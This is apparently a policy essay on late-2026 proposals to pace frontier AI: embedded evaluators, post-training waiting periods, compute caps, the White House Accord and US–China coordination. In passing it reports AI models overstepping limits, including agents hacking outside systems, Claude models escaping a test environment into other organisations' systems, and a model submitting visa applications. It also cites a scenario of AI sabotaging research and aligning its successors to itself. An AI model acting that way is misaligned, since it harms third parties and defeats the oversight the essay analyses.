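An outside audit can show whether a company follows its own safety rules, but it doesn't slow the company down. In the second half of 2026, several people proposed rules that would slow AI development. Dario Amodei and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, made the most detailed proposals. Both think AI is advancing too fast, but they disagree about how much it needs to slow down.

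Three years earlier, in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. No leading developer did. Amodei thought the proposal made little sense, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so using them to study misalignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models extremely useful for the same research. He thinks a slowdown that added a year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger.

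Amodei still rejects a pause. In his November essay, he called stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. He gave three reasons: authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes developers can build it safely.

### Three steps and five principles

Amodei's September plan had three steps, each of which needs more parties to agree than the one before:

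1. Every frontier company takes in embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has already promised to do.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with their governments' support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The November essay is about what Congress should require. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project describes much of its detail in his response, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Amodei wants companies to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to tell the public about serious incidents. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models. Embedded evaluators would become mandatory. A speed limit would prevent what he calls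 full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors with no human intervention or understanding. His fifth principle is to pace the frontier as a whole, and he seems to prefer doing this by blocking models whose safeguards haven't kept up with their capabilities rather than by limiting companies' computing power.

He also wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he opposes weakening companies' existing liability for harm. In June, Amodei's company had been a little more open to overriding state laws, provided the federal law was at least as strong as the company's own proposal.

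### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying everything else, though they don't slow development by themselves. They would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help judge the alignment of finished models and the process that trains them. In October, Anthropic gave employee-like access to six people from METR, the nonprofit that had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators*.

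A permanent presence should catch things that occasional visits miss, as INPO's did at Peach Bottom. But six people can't watch everything, and even OpenAI's staff didn't understand what its agents were doing before the Hugging Face attack.

The more obvious weakness is that Anthropic can withdraw the access. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but readers of the AI Futures Project's proposals pointed out that those supervisors have a legal right to be there. A company that volunteers can give evaluators broad access while the findings are harmless, then restrict it once a finding might delay a training run. Amodei's proposed law would address this by making access compulsory. It would not solve subtler problems, such as evaluators becoming friendly with the people they watch or never learning that a certain project exists.

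### Blocking a model without adequate safeguards

Amodei wants the government to be able to stop a company from training, releasing or internally using a model if the risk to the public is unacceptable. Covering internal use would close a gap in the kill switch bill. He also wants a defined administrative process, so that officials can't make arbitrary or secret decisions like the one that took Fable 5 offline in June.

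The government would measure risk, but nobody has a good way to do that. The company would write the first assessment, and the agencies or licensed testers would check it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) that outside assessors could enforce a numerical limit, for example that no company may cause more than a 1 percent existential risk per month. They think such a rule would be ideal if assessors could apply it competently, because it rewards whatever makes AI safer. A company might accept an algorithm that is ten times less efficient if it lowered the assessed risk.

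The example limit of 1 percent a month is alarming because it adds up to a risk of about 11 percent a year. If four companies each ran at the limit, and their risks were independent, the chance of a catastrophe within a year would be about 38 percent. Compliance with a reassuringly low limit would be much harder to measure, since assessors can hardly tell a risk of 0.01 percent from one of 0.1 percent.

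A company could get around such a rule by seeking out optimistic assessors, training on computers the assessors don't know about, or disputing the assessment. Lifland expects disputes over judgment calls under any procedure, given the state of the science. He would still give the government this power, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own products.

AI companies currently write their own safety standards and judge whether they meet them. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases, and it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra two months earlier. So a safety standard can delay releases, but OpenAI wrote this one, decided whether its model met it, and could loosen it if a rival got ahead.

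### A wait before a model can help build the next one

A waiting period is a fixed time after a model is trained during which its developer may not use it to improve later models. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first for any model with significantly greater capabilities, and would let a qualified agency extend this substantially. The developer could keep using its older models for research during the wait.

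This rule doesn't require anyone to estimate the probability of a disaster. An inspector needs to know when training finished and which models the company's researchers are using. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how it might work:

1. The developer sends an auditor a hash of the new model, a short fingerprint computed from its exact weights.
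2. The clock starts. Until it runs out, the company may use that version only for safety testing, though it may continue training it.
3. After the wait, which might be 10 days at first and rise to 90, the company can use the model for other work.
4. In an emergency, the auditor can release one named version early to deal with a specific incident, and a higher body confirms or reverses the decision.

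The rule deliberately lets training continue during the wait, because stopping it would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

The wait gives testers a chance to find a fault before the model can pass it on to its successor. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested a lag of nine months. They also wanted to postpone when AI models could sabotage research or align the next model to themselves, as Agent-4 tries to do in *AI 2027*.

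A company could evade the rule in many ways. It could improve its models in small steps and deny that any one of them was significantly more capable than the last. annawang would penalize a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption, but someone would still have to detect the false claim. The company could also run the restricted model on servers the auditor can't see, or sell the model to customers during the wait, let one of them do the research, and then buy the results. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, adds that a developer could do its research with a rival's newest model. He concludes that even a waiting period needs auditors who can account for all of a company's computing power.

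Anthropic has adopted a weaker version as an experiment. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also delaying pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks between November and January.

### Capping the compute that goes into better models

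The AI Futures Project prefers a compute cap, a limit on the share of a company's computing power that may go to making models more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026) worked out the most concrete version in November, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. In their illustration, a company initially uses 64 percent of its computing power for capabilities research and 19 percent for serving customers. After the reallocation, capabilities research falls to 19 percent and serving customers rises to 51 percent, while research with little effect on capabilities, including much safety research, rises from 4 to 11 percent.

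Enforcing the cap requires knowing how companies use their chips. Larsen and Dean want each company to log every job on its chips, recording the number of hours, the type of chip, the person or program responsible, and the model or data involved. The company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and sort the jobs into categories, partly by hand and partly with AI. Work that improves capabilities at all would count toward the cap, even if it also helps safety. The company would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would verify them.

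It is hard to decide which projects advance AI capabilities. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully, for example, makes it both safer and more useful, and Larsen and Dean admit that they can't define the boundary precisely. They want companies to publish descriptions of about 30 projects, chosen at random from those the companies classified as having little effect on capabilities, so that outsiders can spot obvious misclassifications.

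In the longer version on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen describe how a company might cheat. They worry most about capabilities work done under another label and research run on computers missing from the company's records. Either could happen without an outright lie by the chief executive, because staff under pressure to meet a target will tend to interpret the definitions loosely. Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown if companies try to evade it. With stronger auditing, they hope to keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all computing power, a company that reported 15 percent could be using 21 percent.

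One proposal is for companies to publish the figures in documents where false statements carry penalties. A company could first include them in the safety framework it must publish under California's SB 53, and later in its financial reports. A chief executive who might be liable for a wrong number will probably have people check it.

An earlier version from August instead set minimums of 70 percent of computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves no more than 5 percent for making models more capable. To avoid arguments over what counts as safety research, companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that work. A company has little reason to disguise a breakthrough as safety research if its competitors can read it right away.

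### How much time each rule would buy

The AI Futures Project has run most of these proposals through its model of AI progress. Its estimates range from a few days to a year.

| Rule | Estimated delay | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | All other research |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | Research with older models |
| Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | Research with older models |
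| 15 percent compute cap | About a year | Research with far less compute |

These figures don't all measure quite the same thing. The figures for the two waiting periods are delays to the first AI that matches the best humans at AI research, which would fully automate the field. Larsen and Dean's figure for the cap is a delay to the "intelligence explosion", the burst of very fast progress they expect from recursive self-improvement. For the pretraining delay, Lifland refers only to dangerous capabilities, and he thinks 2 to 3 days is slightly too low.

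Most of the assumptions favor the rules. Lifland assumes that the cap and the longer wait begin in January 2027, and that the longer wait covers every improvement to a model, however small, while Amodei would apply it only to significant ones. He also assumes that Anthropic keeps the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, although the company has called it an experiment. His numbers are medians of very wide distributions. They also come from people who want a much longer slowdown, so an independent estimate would be useful.

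Still, the ranking makes sense. When a company delays a training run by six weeks, its researchers keep using most of its chips to find better algorithms and cleaner data, and the run benefits from those improvements when it starts. Lifland calls the unused progress a software overhang. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave some support for this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), writing that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. If so, delaying a training run while algorithms keep improving restricts the less important source of progress.

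A waiting period slows a company's research only to the extent that the new model would have sped it up. Suppose a new model makes research 20 percent faster than the old model did. Over a 75-day wait, the company does 75 days' worth of work at the old speed instead of 90, so it loses 15 days' worth. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the company would lose 75 days' worth over the same wait. So the rule matters more as models take over more of the research. Lifland's estimates fit this pattern. The 60- to 90-day wait delays fully automated AI research by about 2 months, but it delays the later point at which AI can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait delays that later point by about 4 weeks.

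A compute cap slows all the research from the day it takes effect, whichever models the researchers use. Cutting research from 64 percent of a company's computing power to 15 percent means halving it about twice. If the company's total computing power doubles every six months, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) assumes, the cut would leave research with the amount of compute it had about a year earlier. This rough estimate is close to Larsen and Dean's.

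A fixed percentage cap doesn't hold research at a constant level, because the company's total computing power keeps growing. By the same arithmetic, a year after the cap takes effect, the company's 15 percent is as much computing power as its 64 percent was before. A regulator who wanted to hold research constant would have to keep lowering the cap. In Gan's model, a lab that starts a year late can follow exactly the same path as before with an eighth of its computing power instead of half.

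In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (posting as elifland and romeo, 2026) rate compute caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. Ignoring politics, they would use both, because a cap works immediately and a waiting period does more later. They would also back either one alone if it proved clearly easier to get adopted.

Kaplan's paper also bears on how a law should pick out the models it covers. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders had usually overestimated the figure. A law that identified dangerous models by the size of the training run alone could miss them, so regulators would have to measure what a model can do. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is a point in favor of capping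 it.

### The antitrust obstacle

Until Congress passes a law, companies that want to slow down together have to agree among themselves, and American antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on. Amodei concedes that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and will need the government's support.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains why an agreement to slow down could raise antitrust problems. If rivals agree to produce less, customers get less than competition would have given them. An agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back better models could count as such an output restriction, however good their reasons. A company that slows down on its own raises little antitrust concern because it hasn't agreed to anything with a rival, but the companies say they can't slow down alone.

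Other forms of cooperation, such as testing one another's models or sharing warnings about incidents, carry less risk, although Felstead lists the exchange of commercially sensitive information as a separate concern. That concern could also apply to compute disclosures, since rivals would value knowing how much of a company's computing power goes into training. Having an auditor collect the details and publish only broad totals would reduce the problem.

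It is unclear how likely a lawsuit would be, but Felstead argues that companies may hold back even if the legal risk is small. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had joint guidelines recognizing that competitors sometimes need to collaborate, but they withdrew them in 2024, the same year Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on safety coordination. Felstead proposes that Congress create an exemption modelled on existing laws for information sharing and joint research, or that the agencies publish guidance on what they will allow. A federal pacing law would go further and avoid most of the difficulty, because companies that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with each other.

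### Too weak?

The mathematician Olle Häggström found Anthropic's 14-day wait so inadequate that he was almost speechless. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he assumes that six more generations of Claude come between the start of recursive self-improvement and the point where people can no longer stop it. Six 14-day waits would then give everybody only 84 more days of life.

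He was being generous to Anthropic, as he says, because he assumed that no progress happens during the waits. Lifland's model includes progress during the waits, and in it the same 14-day rule delays AI development by only 2 to 4 weeks. Lifland still sees some value in practicing the technique, and he would make the wait longer.

Häggström's deeper complaint is that Amodei won't adopt the 60- to 90-day wait unless competitors do the same. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) gives the usual answer, that a company that paused alone would lose its lead without making the world safer.

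That answer is less convincing against a limited pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a version in which one leading company stops its capabilities research, moves the researchers to alignment and products, and invites others to follow. If nobody does, it starts training again. The company would lose some months of its lead but stay in business. In the stag hunt from the first section, each developer will slow down if it trusts the other to do the same, and a visible first move by a company that gives up some of its lead might create that trust. Irving also doubts that companies would find it easier to promise to pause once others have paused, since they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' actions.

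The amount of time needed depends on how quickly safety research makes AI safer, which nobody has measured. Gan, an economist, makes a rough estimate using the AI Futures Project's guesses. In his scenario, going at full speed from an AI that automates software engineering to one that beats top experts at almost everything takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. To keep the danger near 1 percent a month at the end, safety research has to halve it nearly six times. If safety research is as productive as the project's guesses imply, a lab could do this by spending the first 7.5 months entirely on safety and then developing AI on the original schedule, with its spare computing power still going to safety. Amodei's proposed wait would provide less time than that, and a 15 percent cap would provide more, though neither would force a company to spend the time on safety.

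Lifland thinks safety research is much less productive than Gan assumes, so even a year won't be enough. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, longer than the American lead over China allows, and so requires an international agreement. Gan, following the AI Futures Project, puts that lead at four to eight months. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is less worried about the lead because he thinks the more important American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China.

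### Anthropic's interest in slowing everyone down

Karpf's observation that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked everyone to slow down also applies to the November proposals, because a rule that slows all developers equally tends to preserve their order. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage, which is more or less what Karpf suspected. Investors did not seem alarmed by the new commitments. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares, which had started trading by then, rose about 8 percent on the morning the essay came out.

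Amodei hasn't persuaded many of his competitors or critics. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that his proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic.

However, some of what he proposes would hurt Anthropic. He opposes a federal law that would override state laws or shield AI companies from lawsuits, though a company looking for protection would want both. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with him on these two points but doubts much else in his essay. A waiting period would also hurt the leading company most, because it would have the most useful new model sitting idle.

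Amodei seems to like the compute cap less, and self-interest may be the reason. A cap wouldn't necessarily ruin the companies, since it moves chips from research to paying customers, but they have bet heavily on growth. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate that Anthropic entered into agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with commitments that large has a strong reason to prefer rules that let it decide how to use its computing power. This doesn't show that blocking unsafe models is a bad idea, but it is a reason for Congress to get its estimates of delay from someone else.

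### What a delay would cost

Amodei himself makes the case against delay. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a great many people who could have been saved would die because of a year's delay.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears that the delay could become permanent. Progress depends on enormous investment, the argument goes, and investors are easily frightened. A pause would break the momentum and probably bring on an AI winter, a long slump in funding and progress. wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

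This is a better argument against a pause than against pacing. Under a compute cap, companies would sell more to customers than before, so they would have revenue to show their investors. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, KatjaGrace (2026) also finds it hard to believe that people would forget to restart something so valuable.

Gan estimates how much value customers would lose to safety work. Under his best estimate of how productive safety research is, the plan with 7.5 months of safety work would lose them about 4 percent of the value they would have got from AI over five years. Under a stricter plan, which would meet its goals even if safety research were considerably less productive, they would lose 13 percent over five years and nearly all of the value in the first two. The stricter plan would still leave an 8 percent chance of catastrophe.

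Another option may reduce the risk without any delay. A second paper by Gan, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), considers taking the extra computing power for safety from customers rather than from capabilities research. It estimates that this would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger was smaller to begin with. That is a large reduction for a policy that wouldn't shrink the United States' lead, but few people would accept a 51 percent chance of catastrophe, or even 14 percent.

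Slowing down also carries a safety risk that its supporters seldom mention. Some of the danger comes from creating a stronger model, and some grows the longer a dangerous model is in use. Spreading the same progress over more months does not reduce the first danger and prolongs the second, unless safety research improves in the meantime. Amodei's old question about what to do with the extra time is therefore still a good one.

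### Badly made rules

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks governments will soon try to pace AI, and worries that nobody has settled what that would involve. If a frightening incident happens before then, Leicht argues, policymakers will adopt whatever flawed version is available.

Officials may also lack the authority to make companies pace AI development. Lifland and colleagues wrote in August that the government could already require this with little setup time. Some of their readers replied that no existing law mentions limits on training or on the use of computing power, and that Congress designed the Defense Production Act to make factories produce more, not less. The readers seem right about the law, but the export order in June shows that officials sometimes act without a clear one.

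KatjaGrace thinks people in AI policy worry far too much about getting the rules exactly right. She argues that too much regulation would do far less harm than too little, and that a badly designed rule will usually just slow AI down by accident, which would do little harm.

That is probably true of a clumsy cap, but less true of some other rules. The June suspension stopped one developer's products while its rivals carried on. A law that delayed only large training runs could be worse. Algorithms would keep improving during the delay, and companies would use all the improvements at once when the government let training resume, which could cause a sudden jump in capabilities a few months after the law passed. Lifland points out that China could also steal the unused advances.

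Verified compute disclosures are a sensible first step because nearly every version of pacing needs them, and people could use them to tell whether a rule was slowing research or only moving it elsewhere. Larsen and Dean want companies to start publishing them voluntarily, before anyone agrees on a percentage.

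## The White House Accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology executives signed on September 29, 2026, contains none of these pacing rules. The companies promise to check their AI models more carefully, but they could keep every promise and still develop AI as fast as they like. Seventeen days earlier, leaders of four of the six companies had endorsed a slower pace.

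The accord's name is a little misleading. An executive order Trump signed the same day replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" as the government's term, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The accord therefore applies to the frontier models that companies train and sell today.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk for xAI (now SpaceXAI) and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build AI models, did not sign.

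### Four layers of checks

The text has fewer than 400 words, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes most of it, starting with the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. The companies then commit to four layers of controls and audits. The dates came later, from a meeting with officials on December 3, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

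| Layer | What each company promised | Date agreed on December 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment | Roadmap by December 31, 2026; minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Team in place by December 31 |
| Outside auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Auditor hired by December 31 |
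| Board committee | Receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed | "Aim" to meet by January 31 |

The internal controls have to cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and alignment. That is much broader than the voluntary review in the June executive order, which tests only for hacking ability shortly before release. The companies also promised to keep their models from breaking into computer systems they weren't meant to enter. Mascellino connects this clause to incidents that three signatories had disclosed, including four in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organizations' systems. The reported text has no separate provision for models that build their successors.

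The internal team will matter only if executives listen to it. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The companies promised to "empower" their teams, but the accord leaves them to decide what that involves. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists some of the choices: a company could use its own employees, an outside firm or both, and it could audit annually, quarterly or continuously. An annual audit could easily have come too early or too late for the attack on Hugging Face, which happened about six weeks after one of OpenAI's teams saw agents misbehaving.

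The outside auditor has to judge whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so the result depends on what the company intended. In July OpenAI was not using its reasoning monitor on the hacking tests. An auditor who checked only whether the monitor worked where OpenAI had chosen to use it might have found nothing wrong. A stricter auditor could still have failed the company under the separate promise about hacking.

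*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends a broader audit that examines the whole organization, including how it uses models internally, how well it protects its information and how it makes decisions about safety. The paper also proposes a scale of assurance levels to show what a particular audit can and can't establish. It recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The accord specifies no level, so a quick review of documents and a year of close access could both count as an independent assessment.

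### Who sets the standards

The officials at the December meeting belong to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on October 4. Its leaders include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the force adopted its charter in mid-October.

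The companies set the safety standards, not the task force. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, refers to "minimum internal standards for internal controls". The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards and best practices. Until they do, the six companies could each set a different minimum, some weaker than others.

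The order of the dates is also strange. Each company must hire its auditor a month before it must have standards for the auditor to check. The board committee is supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due, so its first review can hardly include an audit of how well they work. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Auditors hired early could help improve the standards, but they would then be auditing rules they had helped write.

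### What "morally binding" means

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no penalty for a company that breaks it. The December deadlines carry no penalty either, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026).

Other laws might make the promises partly enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue a listed company that misleads them. A company that publicly claimed to have an independent auditor when it had none would be taking a real legal risk. But most of the promises are so general that it would be hard to prove anyone had broken them.

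The companies may worry more about angering the president. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the force took its first "action" after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. The force has told AI companies to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The export order against Anthropic in June gave every company reason to take that warning seriously.

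This kind of fear probably makes companies more careful, but it is a poor substitute for a stated penalty. Nobody knows in advance what consequences a violation would bring, or whether officials would treat a company they like the same way as one they don't.

### The case for promises over rules

Trump said AI companies should police themselves, and on the day of the signing he vowed not to "stifle" a technology he expects to surpass the Industrial Revolution. He compared the accord to a constitution and called it "a form of protection" (Political Wire, *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance spoke in favor of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's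 leadership.

These remarks offer little argument for the policy, but a good case can be made for it. It was quick. The companies had agreed to specific dates just over nine weeks after the signing, while AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer were still waiting for a vote in September. Promises are also easier to revise than rules, as the slow loosening of the recombinant DNA guidelines suggests. A company knows its own models better than any official does, and under the accord it has nobody else to blame when one goes wrong, whereas it could blame officials if they had to approve every model.

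Companies also have a commercial reason to be careful, because they will lose customers if they frighten them. "Safety is how trust is earned," Huang said at the White House.

That last point is weakest for the danger that worries many of the companies' own researchers, a misaligned model that works inside the company and helps to train its successor. Customers can punish a company for a harmful product, but they can't see such a model. The precedent is also discouraging. In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, made voluntary safety promises to the Biden White House, including outside testing before release. Those promises may have done some good, but three years later OpenAI was still not monitoring its own tests properly.

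Amodei signed the accord and told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks seems to regard the job as done. The text is consistent with both views. The signatories agreed that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but they set no date for this and named no event that would trigger it.

The clause is also limited to "these steps." If Congress turned the whole accord into law, companies would have to run controls and hire auditors, and they could be penalized for breaking their promises. But the government would still lack the power to block a model whose risks are unacceptable, which Amodei wants it to have.

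### Stopping a release, reading the audit, paying the auditor

Under the accord, only the company can stop a release. The auditor assesses the controls but has no veto. The board committee has to make sure problems get fixed, which might mean delaying a model. A board can normally overrule a chief executive, but at Meta, Zuckerberg has long held a majority of the shareholder votes, so he could remove directors who defied him. The accord gives officials no new authority, so to stop a dangerous release against a company's wishes, they would have to rely on something like the export controls they used in June.

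The audit reports go to the board committee, and the reported terms do not require the company to show them to the government, its rivals or the public. The signatories wrote that the four layers would give the public confidence in the technology, but that seems optimistic if the public has to rely on the company's own account of the results. Even the nuclear operators' institute, which keeps its grades secret from the public, tells every chief executive in the industry how each plant did.

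Each company hires its own auditor and presumably pays it, since the reported terms mention no other source of money. An auditor that hopes to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient. American companies also pay their financial auditors, but after the Enron scandal Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the accounting firms. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists credible oversight of auditors first among five conditions for auditing to work. It also calls for clear liability rules and rapid growth in the number of qualified auditors. The shortage could be a problem right away, because six of the world's largest technology companies agreed to hire auditors within four weeks.

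A company can accept tougher terms than the accord requires. Anthropic, for example, can't veto reports by the METR staff who work inside it. But the accord lets every other signatory choose a more accommodating auditor.

### The Hassabis proposal

In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry standards body. DeepMind's parent company signed the accord, which does not set up such a body and includes only a promise of regular meetings.

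A standards body could fix some of the accord's faults, depending on its rules. It could replace the six internal minimums with one shared minimum that auditors could measure each company against. If it collected all the audit reports, it could compare them and notice when one company's auditor was much more lenient than the rest. It could also charge its members a fee and assign the auditors itself, so that no auditor depended on the company it was checking.

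Stopping a release would be harder. A voluntary body can expel a member, but the expelled developer can keep releasing models unless customers or insurers insist on membership. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization funded by its members, has more power over stockbrokers in the United States. It can fine brokers and bar them from the business because federal law requires most brokerage firms to belong to it, and a government agency supervises its work. An AI standards body with real control over releases would probably need a similar law, which the administration has been trying to avoid.

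Rivals that write standards together may choose ones that suit large companies and burden small ones. The accord's regular meetings carry the same risk, and they also raise the antitrust problem that discourages the companies from agreeing on a slowdown. Having the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission on the task force might reassure the companies, but it doesn't change the law.

### A promise with government witnesses

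The accord falls short of public oversight. A company can stay out of it, as Microsoft and Amazon have, and one that signed can stop complying without breaking any new law. The accord is a weak form of self-regulation because the industry does not enforce anything on its members, and each company answers to its own board.

The task force is the part of the accord that could develop into public oversight. Its officials already meet the companies, agree on deadlines with them and demand incident reports. They could also ask for the full audits and announce when a company misses a deadline. A company could still refuse, but it would have to do so publicly. The first test is December 31, when it should be easy to find out whether all six companies have hired an auditor and whom they chose.

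None of this directly affects the speed of the race. The checks might occasionally slow a company down, when they reveal a problem that takes time to fix. They could do more if they led the companies to trust one another, as the stag hunt requires. But Anthropic learns nothing about OpenAI from an audit that goes only to OpenAI's board. The companies could change that without waiting for Congress by sharing their auditors' main findings at the meetings they have already promised to hold.

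## A slowdown agreed between the United States and China

The White House Accord covers six American companies and no Chinese ones. China is the Trump administration's main reason for not asking the companies to slow down. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the president rejected a slowdown in September because he sees AI as a contest with China that the United States has to win. A deal that slowed AI development in both countries would answer that objection if each could check that the other was complying.

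### The case for racing

In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, he said "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*).

If the United States slowed down alone, China would probably keep going. China has not promised to slow down. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a player who expects their rival to race does best by racing too.

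A lead also brings security. The country with the best hacking models can fix holes in its own software before an enemy finds them, and can decide whether to exploit holes in the enemy's. This is partly why Bessent welcomed Anthropic's Mythos in April, even though the company was fighting the Pentagon in court. If AI models start to build their successors, a country that is a few months ahead might improve its models faster than a rival can copy them, turning a small lead into a decisive one. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* also argues that whoever builds the most capable systems first will shape the rules for everyone, and that an authoritarian government could use such systems for repression and for military advantage over democracies.

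The American lead is short enough that a slowdown could erase it. In April, Bessent put it at three to six months, according to Curtis's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. In late May he said China was "trailing substantially", according to IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*. Measurements from the autumn are closer to his first estimate. Epoch AI, a research group, found in October that models with downloadable weights, the best of which are Chinese, were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December that the best Chinese model of this kind was about three months behind the best closed models on general benchmarks. Both compared publicly available models, and the leading American companies have stronger unreleased ones.

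In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but doubts that a Chinese lead would be as dangerous as Amodei and Bessent think. He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, engineers and alliances also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make those things irrelevant. The case for racing is weakest on this point, because a lead protects a country only if its own models behave as intended, and OpenAI's models did not in July.

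There is also reason to doubt that China would pull ahead. Bessent told Congress in September that Chinese companies distill American models, training their own models on the answers of closed American ones (Revell (2026), in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). A company that advances by copying will catch up if the leader stops, but it will then have nobody to copy. For this reason, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argues in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that slowing the United States would slow China too. How much China would slow is uncertain, since Chinese companies also do their own research.

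### Whether a slowdown can fit inside the lead

Amodei thinks the United States could coordinate pacing with China without losing its lead. But the year or two of extra time he hopes for is longer than any of the estimates above. The waiting period he proposes, with an estimated delay of about two months, might be just short enough to preserve the lead, but a 15 percent compute cap would cause a delay of about a year, which is longer than the lead.

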